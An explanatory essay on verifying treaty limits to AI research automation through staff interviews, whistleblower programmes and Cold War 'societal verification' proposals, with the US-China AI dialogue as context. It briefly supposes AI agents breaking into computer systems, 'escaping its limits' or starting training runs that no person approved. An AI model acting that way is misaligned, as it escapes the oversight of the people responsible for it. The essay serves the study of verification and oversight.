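# Researcher interviews, whistleblower channels and societal verification of AI research automation

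## What inspectors would need to learn from people

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do AI research and engineering: writing code, running experiments, interpreting results and, at the most advanced stage, deciding what to try next. Under some proposals, states would limit it by agreement, while others are based on the expectation that states will threaten a rival that completes it. In either case, a government would need to know how much of its research a foreign laboratory had automated, and the people who know that best work there.

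Human-source verification means checking compliance through what people know and say, rather than through sensors, satellites or chip records. Staff may come forward voluntarily, inspectors may question them, or analysts may compare the number of researchers with their output. The idea is older than AI. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who campaigned against nuclear weapons, used the term "societal verification" for monitoring a treaty through citizens and professional communities, alongside technical inspection.

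### From assistant to researcher

Research can be automated to different degrees. At the low end, a researcher asks a model to write a function or explain an error message and does everything else themselves. Further along, a person defines a task and checks the result, and the system carries out the steps in between. At the far end, AI runs the research without people. It picks the question, designs and runs the experiment, interprets the result and starts on the next experiment, which may be training its own successor.

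On 6 September 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", a system that works under a person's direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system, which puts the intern in the middle of this range. OpenAI's next goal is closer to the end of the range. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in October 2025 that "a legitimate AI researcher" was plausible by March 2028.

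OpenAI's figures give different impressions of how automated its research already is. By mid-August, its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent labour for every workday of human labour, where an agent is a model that works through a task with software tools. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the ratio shows how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Other figures suggest less automation. In the preceding six months, over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output when OpenAI sorted it by the kind of research work it served. OpenAI produced all these figures itself and used an AI classifier to judge which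 tasks had succeeded.

A treaty would have to choose among such measures, because they can give different results. A company could keep a person formally in charge of every project while running a hundred agent-workdays for each human one. Another could let a handful of agents work entirely alone on a minor problem. The treaty's wording would determine whether either company broke the rule and what inspectors needed to ask. Inspectors could find the number of agents in the company's logs, but to learn who decided to start a training run, they would need to ask someone who was there.

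Inspectors would need to check what each company means by "researcher". OpenAI counts every member of its research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. A company that counted only scientists would report a very different ratio of agents to people, even if it did the same work.

### Why a rival might act

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) argues that states will act to stop a rival from fully automating AI research. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They reason that if a laboratory built one AI that could do world-class AI research by itself, much faster than a human, it could run ten thousand copies around the clock. Even if the copies sped research up only tenfold, they would make a decade of progress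 in a year.

A rival has reason to stop the leading state's AI project before it finishes. The leading state may gain a military advantage that nobody can counter if it keeps control of what it builds, and other states are in danger too if it loses control. The rival's options range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Since each side knows the other has this reason to intervene, each should hesitate to attempt such a project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

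The crux is how much automation speeds up AI progress. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of code and experiments, because tasks that resist automation become the bottleneck and computing power stays limited. If those limits hold, a fully automated laboratory might gain only a modest lead, and an attack on it would be hard to justify. OpenAI is less reassuring about what happens if those limits do not hold. It writes that it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems improves the next.

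However large the speed-up really is, the threat works only if the state that makes it can tell when its rival has crossed the line. It may attack a laboratory whose agents are still only assisting human scientists, or it may wait for proof and get it too late. The second error is most likely in the case that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear most, where the last step is quick. A state that stops short of full automation also avoids attack only if its rival can see that it has stopped. So even without a treaty, a government might have a selfish reason to let outsiders talk to its researchers.

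### Declarations, and two ways to test them

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines two roles in verification. The Prover tries to show credibly that it is keeping an agreement. The Verifier examines whatever information it can get and draws its own conclusion. In a treaty between equals, each state plays both roles at once.

The Prover's main instrument is the declaration, a formal statement of what laboratories and large training projects it has and how much of the work people do. The Verifier has to check whether the declaration is accurate and complete. Suppose a state declares three research projects, each with human scientists in charge. To check accuracy, inspectors visit the three projects and find out whether the scientists really are in charge. To check completeness, they must satisfy themselves that there is no fourth project,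 but they have no address to visit and can't rule one out by confirming that the state described the other three accurately.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, divides the same two problems into four tasks. For declared computing, the Verifier must confirm that a company produced its models and their outputs in the way it claims, and that these have the properties the rules require. For undeclared computing, the Verifier must account for the use of every known data centre, and rule out hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

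Their scheme covers rules on models, data and code wherever thousands of chips run for months. A rule about research automation is an awkward fit, because the same chips can run the same model whether the request came from a paying customer, a company researcher or another agent that nobody was watching. A record of which model ran, and for how long, doesn't show who or what sent the request. Fuller records might, but they would contain the research itself, which is what a company least wants to show a foreign inspector. Harack and colleagues call the general problem the transparency-security tradeoff, meaning that the openness that proves compliance may leave a state less secure.

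The technical methods are also unfinished. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect Provers to be able to get around checks built into or attached to chips until research and infrastructure have advanced much further. They think methods that rely on personnel could give some assurance with relatively little preparation. Those methods could therefore serve at least as a stopgap, and they may be more useful than that for verifying research automation, because the dispute is about whether people or AI did the work.

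Three methods draw on people with the Prover's agreement:

- Voluntary reports. A whistleblower programme lets insiders report violations, and protects or rewards them for it. Baker and colleagues consider such programmes ready to implement, but unsure in effect, because so much depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are.
- Interviews. Inspectors question staff, who may expose a violation without intending to, for instance by contradicting one another. The weak point is the accomplice who lies well.
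- Staff numbers against output. Analysts ask whether the people on the payroll could have produced the work alone. This headcount-to-output comparison is not among the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues describe.

Espionage also uses human sources, but it needs nobody's consent. Baker and colleagues list it among the personnel-based methods under national intelligence activities, which also include intercepting signals and hacking. Harack and colleagues class it with satellite photography as a technique that one state can use on another without its help. A government that relies on deterrence and has no treaty may have only espionage and what companies choose to publish. In a dispute, however, other countries cannot easily check what a spy reports. An inspector's interview leaves a record that both sides know about, and if the Prover refuses to allow one, the refusal is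 itself evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could define such a refusal as a violation.

### Why little shows from outside

Unlike a secret nuclear programme, a company that automates its research may not need special material or plants. It already has the chips, and the change from people to agents happens in software, in the same buildings where the people worked.

A laboratory can change how it uses its computing without much change in the total, as OpenAI did in August 2026. On 7 August early evidence suggested that a new model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, and OpenAI confined work on it to more secure research environments. Over the following week the computing that OpenAI gave to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, fell by 59.2 per cent. Researchers used the freed chips for other models, which offset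 about 85 per cent of the drop, and the total across the workloads that OpenAI analysed hardly changed. A foreign analyst reading the power meter would probably have noticed very little. A bigger interruption would be easier to spot, and OpenAI's temporary shutdown of a training service on 20 July caused a sharp fall in computing for reinforcement learning, but a laboratory that gradually hands work over to agents has no reason to shut anything down.

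The clearest signs of automation that OpenAI reports are small changes inside the company. Researchers posted less in one of the main internal channels where they ask other teams for technical help. Attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI attributes these changes to agents that are good at troubleshooting. An inspector could have learned about them from any engineer on those teams, but not from satellite images.

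### Which employees know what

This knowledge is spread across a company. The table lists what a person in each job could plausibly observe and which part of a declaration that observation would help test.

| Staff | What the job could show them | What it would help to test |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Whether they still choose the experiments; how often they have to correct an agent | Accuracy: the declared degree of automation |
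| Research support engineers | Whether people or agents start the runs; who still asks for help | Accuracy, from a second angle |
| Managers | Who decides to scale, pause or release; whether they still fill vacant posts; which projects exist | Accuracy and completeness |
| Data-centre staff | Which machines run and when; halls or clusters missing from the site plan | Completeness at known sites |
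| Finance staff | Spending on agents for in-house use against the wage bill; payments to unfamiliar sites | Accuracy and completeness |
| Procurement staff | Orders for chips, power and rented computing, with delivery addresses | Completeness: hidden sites |

No one listed in the table sees everything. A researcher can describe the automation of her own project in detail but not know about another project across town. A technician knows that a hall full of chips is busy but may not know what they are running. Managers have the broadest view, but they also have the most to lose if a violation is discovered. A Verifier would want answers from several kinds of staff and would look for inconsistencies between them.

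Inspectors could learn more from finance staff than they might expect. By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. An accountant could see such sums rise relative to the wage bill without reading any code. This would show that the balance between paid people and paid computing had shifted, but not who was making the decisions.

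As automation advances, the witnesses in the first row of the table will be the first to disappear. Researchers are the best witnesses to who does the research, and automation replaces them. Someone will still have to order the chips and pay the electricity bill, so the witnesses who remain longest could help to find a hidden site but could say least about what goes on inside it.

### No treaty, and a dialogue

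No treaty limits AI research automation or gives foreign inspectors a right to question laboratory staff about it. Companies that disclose information about their own automation, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, do so voluntarily. The closest thing to a negotiation is a dialogue between the United States and China, which has so far dealt with other matters.

The two governments first discussed AI within their trade talks in September 2026, as China's commerce ministry announced in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, led the two sides. After President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a standing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)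 presents the two statements together, and they differ little except in the dialogue's name. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, while China's State Council calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

The channel is for emergencies. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consultancy, said a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Each government would first need domestic rules requiring its major companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Beijing could learn through such a channel that an American agent had escaped its limits, but not how much of the research at that agent's laboratory people still do. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official,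 thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear.

Bessent described a somewhat wider agenda on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Neither item involves a declaration the other side could check.

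Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for AI to always remain under human control, which is broader and vaguer. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the military understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks.

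That understanding concerns weapons, but it poses the same problem as a limit on research automation. Compliance depends on whether a person made a decision or was merely present while a machine made it, and the most reliable witnesses are the people in the room. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The next round of the dialogue will remain part of the trade talks and is set for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網.

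## Arms-control proposals for reporting by citizens and scientists

In the late 1950s, a few American scholars proposed that ordinary people should report violations of disarmament treaties to an international authority, even when the violator was their own government. One of them called the idea "inspection by the people". Over the following decades, lawyers and physicists worked out many of the details, including how to get a message past a censor and how an authority could tell true reports from false ones. They were concerned with nuclear missiles, but much of what they wrote applies to any activity a state can hide indoors.

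### One leak among thousands

*Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian, 2023) recounts that Leo Szilard, a physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb, suggested a role for the public in a 1946 essay. Two people independently turned the idea into a method in the later 1950s: Lewis Bohn, who wrote a memorandum on it for the research institute RAND, and Seymour Melman, who taught industrial engineering at Columbia University. Under this method, which RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960) describes as seeking violations "in people, not in places", inspectors would look for someone who knew about the violation rather than for the missiles, factories or traces of radioactivity that ordinary inspectors sought.

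Melman (1958), in *Inspection for Disarmament*, based his case for such reporting on the labour needed to build a secret missile force. He estimated that a state would need 200 to 400 large missiles to devastate one of the world's larger land areas. An intercontinental missile cost about $2 million. At $5 for an hour's work, including the work that went into its materials and parts, each missile took 400,000 hours, or 200 people working for a year. The whole force would take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years. Melman thought that with so many people involved, a single leak would be enough to frustrate the use of a secret stockpile, as Bansak (2012) reports in an article on the idea's history.

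AI research automation weakens this argument because it leaves fewer potential witnesses as it advances. The violator Melman described had to hire tens of thousands of workers, but the managers of an automated laboratory can dismiss all but the researchers they trust.

Melman didn't promise certainty even for missiles. He considered a system workable if it made evasion extremely difficult, and he wanted inspectors to combine several methods, since each has different weaknesses. He also thought the odds favoured the inspectors. A complex weapon needs many special components, so inspectors have to detect only a few of the many points where a violator must hide its work at once.

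### A duty to report, a reward and asylum

In *World Peace Through World Law*, the American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn proposed a revised United Nations Charter, with a UN Inspection Service to supervise general disarmament. Anyone with information about a violation would have to report it to the Inspection Service immediately. The General Assembly would make rules for rewarding informants and for giving them and their families asylum, and no nation could penalise them, directly or indirectly. Rotblat (1993) reproduces the relevant passages in *Societal Verification*.

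In *The Voice of the Dolphins* (1961), Szilard set the informant's reward at one million dollars, tax-free, which the accused government would pay. The government would get its money back if the information later turned out to be invalid. The refund would spare an innocent government the cost of a false report, but it would also give a guilty one another reason to dispute the finding.

Bohn approved of rewards but also wanted reporting to be compulsory. His treaty would require every government to make it a crime to violate the agreement or to withhold information about a violation from the control agency. An employee would then break national law by staying silent about a secret programme, rather than by disclosing it, as is normally the case. Governments would have to publicise these laws, and failure to do so would be a major violation of the treaty.

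Informants also needed a way to contact the authority. Portnoy (1971), in *Arms Control Procedure*, a law-journal article that re-examined the whole idea, collects the suggestions. Bohn wanted telephone offices throughout each country, so that callers could stay anonymous even if the government tapped the lines. Szilard wanted offices where an informant could walk in with his family, make a deposition and receive asylum. In a 1967 paper on popular inspection, the Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung called on fellow scientists to design a free transistor radio for every household that could send and receive on the authority's wavelength. Others wanted the authority to question prominent scientists and engineers at regular intervals. This proposal is the closest to the personnel interviews now being discussed for AI.

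Portnoy thought all these schemes intruded on national sovereignty more than necessary, and probably more than governments would accept. In September 1960, however, a scientist asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, whether he would agree to turn whole populations into an inspection force that reported to an international agency. Khrushchev solemnly promised to sign such a proposal at any time, but nothing came of it.

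### Portnoy's four conditions

By 1971, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating over strategic missiles, politicians and academics had almost completely ignored popular reporting for a decade. Bansak puts this down to the intensifying Cold War and to reconnaissance satellites, which gave governments something else to rely on. Portnoy thought the idea deserved another look, but only if four conditions held together:

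- enough people are willing to report violations;
- they can reach the authority through a secure channel;
- they are likely to learn of a violation and to recognise it as one;
- the authority can find out whether a report is true.

Portnoy thought willingness to report would be the hardest to establish. He doubted that rewards would help, since a hostile government could block the payment and prevent the informant from leaving the country. He also expected little from a law like Bohn's. When a government signs a treaty and then secretly breaks it, its citizens face two contradictory policies. Portnoy thought most people in that position would do nothing, especially if circumstances had changed and the violation seemed justified. Laboratory staff could easily face the same conflict. For example, an engineer who believes that a foreign rival is already cheating may regard her own employer's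 violation as self-defence.

Portnoy put more hope in persuading people that the treaty served both their country and themselves. He took up Melman's suggestion that the authority be guaranteed a minimum of broadcasting time and newspaper space to make the case. Opinion polls in seven democracies had found wide support for reporting by the public. Fear was harder to deal with, because no change in the law could protect an informant from informal reprisals or from being shunned by neighbours. Portnoy answered that any sign of a government silencing people would count as evidence of a violation, and that the authority could make spot checks for such signs.

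He thought ordinary post would do as the channel, because anyone can test it. Each side would send test letters from various parts of the other's territory to the authority's published address. If a letter went missing or showed signs of tampering, that would be evidence that the government was hiding something, and sanctions could follow. The test doesn't require any real informants. If a censor removed one letter in ten at random, thirty test letters would have about a 96 per cent chance of losing at least one. A censor who removed only the letters posted near a secret laboratory would be much harder to catch, unless the testers posted theirs from the same streets. The test is also better at detecting stolen letters than copied ones. A skilful censor could read every letter and send it on, and informants could then be imprisoned even though the channel passed its tests.

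People's ability to recognise a violation depended on how the government divided up the work. Earlier writers had pointed out that even the relatively simple V-2 rocket had over 80,000 parts, so a government could never keep every potential informant out of the factories. Portnoy asked how many factory workers would know what they were contributing to, particularly in a country as secretive as the Soviet Union. Melman proposed that the authority advertise in technical journals, describing the processes, machines, dimensions and temperatures that pointed to forbidden work. An AI treaty would need a similar list of signs that an engineer can observe, such as training runs that no person approved. An instruction to report "excessive automation" would leave each engineer to decide what was excessive.

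The authority would also receive many wrong reports, some from people who were honestly mistaken and others from a government trying to bury true reports under false ones. Even ambiguous reports could be damaging if each one set off an international crisis. Portnoy complained that advocates of popular reporting had noticed these dangers without trying to solve them. He looked for a model in the European Commission of Human Rights, which took complaints from individuals against their own governments.

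The Commission had received over 4,600 applications since 1953. It rejected about 4,400 of them, or 95 per cent, without asking the government concerned to comment, and about 150 more after the government had responded. Of the remaining 53, 39 raised the same issue, and by Portnoy's count only about 18 cases went on to the Committee of Ministers or the European Court of Human Rights. So a small institution can handle thousands of complaints while involving governments in very few. But the figures don't show how many well-founded complaints the Commission rejected, which matters most for a treaty like this. Applicants to the Commission could also usually document what had happened to them, whereas someone who reports a secret project may have no evidence beyond his own testimony.

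Portnoy's own procedure, like the Commission's, had three steps. The authority would forward reports about one country to its adversary, which would check them against its satellite photographs and intelligence from its spies, and drop most of them. If a report still seemed serious, the accused government would have to explain itself with documents and, if necessary, an inspection. If it could not or would not, it would face sanctions.

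This screening would work badly for research automation because the adversary would have little to compare a report with. It would have to choose between dropping reports that might be true and demanding an inspection each time. Portnoy recognized that forwarded reports might reveal legitimate secrets, and that an adversary might insist on an inspection that the accused government considered espionage. He concluded that popular reporting should begin as a supplement to conventional methods, and that states could rely on it more as they got used to handling reports together.

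### Research, which satellites cannot see

The strongest reason to rely on citizens and scientists despite these difficulties was that they could detect weapons research. Portnoy divided making a weapon into research and development, testing, production and deployment. Seismic and atmospheric instruments could detect tests from far away, and satellites could photograph deployed missiles. Research and production happened indoors, and no conceivable number of inspectors could search every building that might house them. But advanced research needed sophisticated facilities and highly skilled staff at a few important centres, and those staff knew what they were working on. They could also report on a weapon's quality, whereas conventional methods mostly counted weapons.

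Early warning also helps because governments give up a weapon more readily before they have spent billions on it, and because the victim of a violation has more time to respond, which makes cheating less attractive. Portnoy did not want to ban all military research, since so much of it overlapped with civilian science. He wanted negotiators to hear about new developments early enough to act on them.

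Portnoy's test case was the MIRV, a missile that carries several warheads and aims each at a different target. Verifying it has much in common with verifying an automated laboratory. A satellite cannot tell whether a missile has one warhead or several, and an inspector would have to stand within a few feet of it, which neither side was likely to allow. Even then, the owner might have swapped the warheads before the visit, but the people who fitted them would know. Portnoy suggested that the two governments ban MIRV tests, which each could monitor from outside, and ban deployment too, with reports from citizens as extra assurance. Staff borrowed from the UN would receive and sort the letters. The agreements that the two powers signed in 1972 did not limit MIRVs, and nobody tried the scheme.

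Portnoy conceded that a small enough group could get away with a violation, so the risk of undetected cheating depends on how large a violation must be to bring an advantage. If a treaty froze each side at more than 1,000 launchers on land and 500 at sea, neither could build enough extra missiles to matter without many thousands of its citizens knowing. But under a treaty that abolished nuclear weapons, a "small cabal" of scientists and politicians might put together three or four warheads that would fit in suitcases.

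Research automation could have many witnesses or few. If a whole industry moves its research from people to agents, thousands of employees will see it happen, but perhaps only a dozen people need to know if one laboratory lets one model direct its research. A treaty that forbade only that last step would depend on those few people to report violations. A limit that applied earlier, while laboratories still employ many researchers, would have more potential witnesses but would also restrict more ordinary work.

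### Rotblat's legal duty

Joseph Rotblat took up the idea again after the Cold War, when abolishing nuclear weapons seemed a practical aim for the first time in decades. He judged technical verification good enough to police cuts down to a few per cent of existing arsenals, but not to police complete elimination. For other weapons, he wrote, states generally accept methods that are 90 to 95 per cent effective, but in a disarmed world even a few hidden nuclear weapons could let their owner blackmail everyone else. He wanted societal verification to close most of the gap left by technical methods.

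Rotblat proposed two forms of societal verification. In citizen's reporting, members of the public would report what they happened to find out. Whistle-blowing, as he used the word, was more systematic. Organisations of scientists and technologists would monitor their own professions by keeping a register of people with the relevant skills and watching for signs of a secret project, such as unexplained recruitment or people changing employer or ceasing to publish. A scientist could therefore help to expose a project without having worked on it.

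Rotblat argued that the treaty itself had to require each state to pass a law making reporting a duty. Telling an international body about a secret weapons programme is ordinarily treason, but such a law would require citizens to do it. It would also remove some of the stigma of informing on colleagues, which deters many decent people. Some objected that this infringed sovereignty. Rotblat replied that every treaty does, and pointed out that Britain, which has since left the European Union, had accepted the precedence of European Community law. He admitted that a law would not be enough and that people would need a great deal of education before they acted on it. This brings him closer to Portnoy, who doubted that such laws would secure much cooperation.

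He also disagreed with his predecessors about how to treat informants. He thought that rewards might encourage false reports and that people should act from moral obligation. To deter hoaxers, he suggested that the authority disregard anonymous reports and perhaps punish deliberate lies. Disregarding anonymous reports would make the authority's work easier, but it would exclude the frightened callers for whom Bohn had designed his telephone offices. The drafters of an AI treaty would also have to decide whether to accept anonymous reports. Even if they did, an engineer on a team of a dozen might think that describing what she had seen would identify her almost as surely as giving her name.

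Dictatorships were the obvious difficulty, and Rotblat discussed Iraq under Saddam Hussein as an example. If Iraq refused to join the treaty, other states would treat its refusal as a declaration that it meant to build the bomb. If it joined, it would have to accept monitoring offices on its territory, where citizens could report. He did not explain how an Iraqi scientist could reach such an office unobserved.

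Commercial secrecy would be another obstacle for the professional watchdogs in AI. Rotblat expected nuclear disarmament to end legitimate secrecy in science by closing or converting weapons laboratories such as Livermore in California. In an open profession, colleagues would notice if someone disappeared. AI companies keep much of their research secret for commercial reasons, and they would still have those reasons under a treaty that limited automation but left them in business.

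### What became law

No arms-control treaty in force gives citizens a duty to report their government to an international authority. Clark and Sohn's rewards and asylum, Szilard's million dollars, Galtung's radios and Portnoy's test letters were never put into practice. The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closest. It requires its members to make violations a crime under their own law, as Bohn proposed, but does not require them to criminalize the failure to report a violation.

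The most complete draft is the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, which disarmament campaigners wrote to show what a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons could look like. According to the summary in *Supporting Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (2015), it includes citizen reporting, which Rotblat called societal verification, as a means of verification and offers whistleblower protection to citizens who report suspected violations. An international agency would publish most of the information it gathered but withhold anything that might endanger commercial secrets or national security. The model has a separate article on the rights and obligations of persons, which Weiss, in *Taking the Law Seriously*, treats as one of its main parts. Costa Rica circulated a revised version to other governments in 2007, but it has not become a treaty.

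Rotblat's idea came closest to adoption in the negotiations over the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Glaser, Mian and Tamara Patton submitted a paper on verifying the treaty to the 2017 conference. The proposals there included a "Rotblat clause" that would have prescribed ways for citizens to report and protections for those who did. The negotiators did not agree to it, even though the states that wanted the treaty were the ones most opposed to nuclear weapons and had no arsenals to hide. States with something to protect would presumably be harder to persuade. They also have fewer treaties to which they could add such a clause, since New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, has expired, according to Open Nuclear Network.

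### From insiders to smartphones

Interest in societal verification returned after 2010, but focused on a different kind of witness. Rose Gottemoeller, then acting US Under Secretary of State for arms control, suggested that citizens could help detect violations with the sensors in their phones. Bansak gives the example of a nuclear test ban, which whole populations could help monitor by installing an app that registers tremors. Hinderstein and Hartigan (2012) report in *Societal Verification* that the State Department was also exploring "public verification challenges", which a government would issue to prove that it was complying.

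Enthusiasts often cited a 2009 experiment in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, put up ten red balloons in parks across the United States and challenged the public to find them. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had used incentives to recruit nearly 5,400 people in about a day and a half, located all ten in under nine hours. The balloons were eight feet across and in plain view, whereas a crowd with phones cannot find out who chose a laboratory's next experiment.

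Two years later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the American non-profit organisation where Hinderstein and Hartigan worked, published a longer study, *Redefining Societal Verification* (2014). It defines societal verification as a process by which states or international organisations use information from individuals or expert communities to verify a treaty. The information could come from social media, commercial satellite images or company records of suspicious orders. Officials could observe what people had already published or mobilise them to produce new information. Gastelum's *Societal Verification for Nuclear Nonproliferation and Arms Control* uses the same division.

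The new definition excluded insiders. NTI did not want a system that relied on "the tasking of citizens to become whistleblowers or amateur spies". It rejected the older name, "inspection by the people", because that concept depended almost exclusively on whistleblowing, left out the mass of data the public now produces, and did not reflect that governments make the final judgement on compliance. The last point is fair, though Portnoy had already given governments that role. The change made some sense for nuclear weapons, since reactors and missile bases are visible from above, but for research automation it excludes the most useful witnesses.

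Bryan Lee, a non-proliferation specialist who sat on NTI's working group, had doubts about even the nuclear uses of societal verification. In WMD Junction's *Revisiting The Promise of Societal Verification in the Age of Social Media*, he pointed out that social media offer informants no anonymity, since states control the gateways to the internet and researchers have traced supposedly anonymous data back to individuals. Misinformation also spreads through the same channels. Lee preferred to enlist selected experts rather than the general public.

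Some people also disclose information unintentionally. Hinderstein and Hartigan cite the man who unknowingly described the American raid on Osama bin Laden's compound on Twitter as it happened, and ask what protection such a person should have. They found that existing law was poorly equipped to protect either intentional or unintentional whistleblowers. An AI engineer who complains online that agents have taken over her team's experiments could also become an unintentional whistleblower.

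### The critics of transparency

The revival produced a thriving community of analysts who study satellite images and other public data. *Revisiting Societal Verification for Nuclear Non-proliferation and Arms Control* (Al-Sayed, 2022) disputes the impression that more transparency will almost surely lead to a world secure from nuclear danger. Al-Sayed argues that states have co-opted today's efforts to serve American and Western interests, and that these efforts do little to curb the danger. She also argues that they have lost the political purpose of the original idea, in which citizens held their own governments to account.

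Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian describe how this happens. Most of the analysts and funding are in the United States and Western Europe, so analysts tend to look where Western governments are already worried. They buy images of a suspect site and publish what they find, the press reports it, politicians call for an investigation, and the investigation raises new questions, so the analysts buy more images. At each step, a country's secrecy counts as evidence that it is dangerous. The countries under scrutiny may trust the process less each time, and knowledge of a rival's weapons can encourage an arms race.

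Portnoy had argued nearly the opposite in 1971. He wrote that nuclear deterrence requires each side to know something of the other's military capacity, which made the traditional concern with secrecy obsolete. Both arguments apply to states that threaten to attack a rival's AI laboratory. Openness can protect a laboratory that has stopped short of full automation, but it also shows a rival when to strike one that has nearly reached it. A government that expects its laboratory to come that close will therefore not want the engineers there to talk to foreigners.

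Al-Sayed's objection is weaker against insider reporting under a treaty than against satellite monitoring. American analysts who study Chinese data centres will produce the lopsided scrutiny she describes, but a treaty could require both American and Chinese engineers to report on their own side. Even then, most of the information would come from the country where engineers had less to fear, and that country's government would soon notice the imbalance.

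## Designs for a protected reporting channel in an AI treaty

Rotblat did not explain how a scientist in a dictatorship could reach a monitoring office unobserved. The whistleblower programme that Baker and colleagues designed for AI agreements in 2025 would address this by requiring the Prover to send its staff to the office regularly, whether or not they had anything to report. Their programme has the most practical detail, while the fullest legal text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligent AI.

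### Visits that everyone makes

Baker and colleagues assume that a dishonest Prover would try to block or alter informants' messages as well as punish the senders. Encryption and anonymising software such as Tor protect a message as it crosses the internet, but they are little help to someone who works in view of a camera or on a computer her employer has tampered with. The Verifier would therefore secure its own building near the laboratory, where staff would report in person.

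A visit would still give an informant away if only informants made one, so the Prover would have to send all the relevant employees for brief, periodic visits. The Verifier would also keep every visitor for the same length of time, because informants might otherwise stay longer to describe violations, and an observer could identify them.

A laboratory could manage to interview every contributor to a model for half an hour a month. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that companies had named for well-known models, and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. Interviewing all 1,254 would take 627 hours a month, or about four rooms in use throughout the working week. Suppliers would be harder to cover, because TSMC, which makes most of the world's AI chips, and Amazon's cloud-computing business each have around 100,000 employees. The Verifier would have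 to pick out those most likely to know something. Employees whom nobody watches closely might be able to use Tor after all.

The Prover could also cheat by omitting people who know about a violation from the list, or by sending impostors. The Verifier could compare the list with publications and social media, test whether visitors know what their jobs require, and check whether the staff size is normal for such a laboratory. Each impostor would also be another person who could report the deception. But automation weakens the check on staff numbers. If a laboratory declares forty researchers where its competitors once had two hundred, it may be hiding the rest, or AI agents may be doing their work.

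### Reading the employer's declaration

Compartmentalisation can keep an employee from knowing that her work is part of a violation, but she may still know something that contradicts her employer's declaration. Baker and colleagues therefore propose letting her read the parts of the declaration that concern her work.

The Prover would load its declaration, which might include training code and a list of how much computing each project received, onto a personal computer in the Verifier's building. The employee would read it with a representative of each side in the room, neither of whom could see the screen or keyboard. The Verifier would know that she had read the declaration, the Prover would know that the inspectors had not, and her employer could not see her answers. The Verifier could also extract a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. By comparing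 hashes, it could check that the Prover was not showing its staff an honest declaration and the inspectors a false one.

This step would suit a limit on research automation particularly well. A treaty could require the declaration to name the person who approved each large training run. An engineer who was listed as approving forty runs she had never heard of would have something specific to report, even if she knew nothing else about the project.

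The Prover needs protection too, because a foreign inspector alone with its engineers could collect trade secrets. Both sides would agree in advance that staff may give a general description of a violation and enough information to investigate it, but no digital copies of models, data or code. They could also agree which questions inspectors may ask, so that employees could tell the Prover if an inspector pressed them for more. However, an employer that may ask its staff about their visits could intimidate them, so a treaty would need to let employees complain about an inspector without having to describe the whole conversation.

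Paying informants might encourage people to speak, but it might also encourage them to invent violations. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when someone can confirm an allegation independently. This would deter most invented allegations but leave some honest informants unpaid, especially those who report that an agent made a decision without a document to prove it. Baker and colleagues also suggest training, hiring practices and public statements from political leaders that reporting is legitimate. They doubt that all this would overcome a Prover that put great effort into compartmentalising work and keeping staff loyal.

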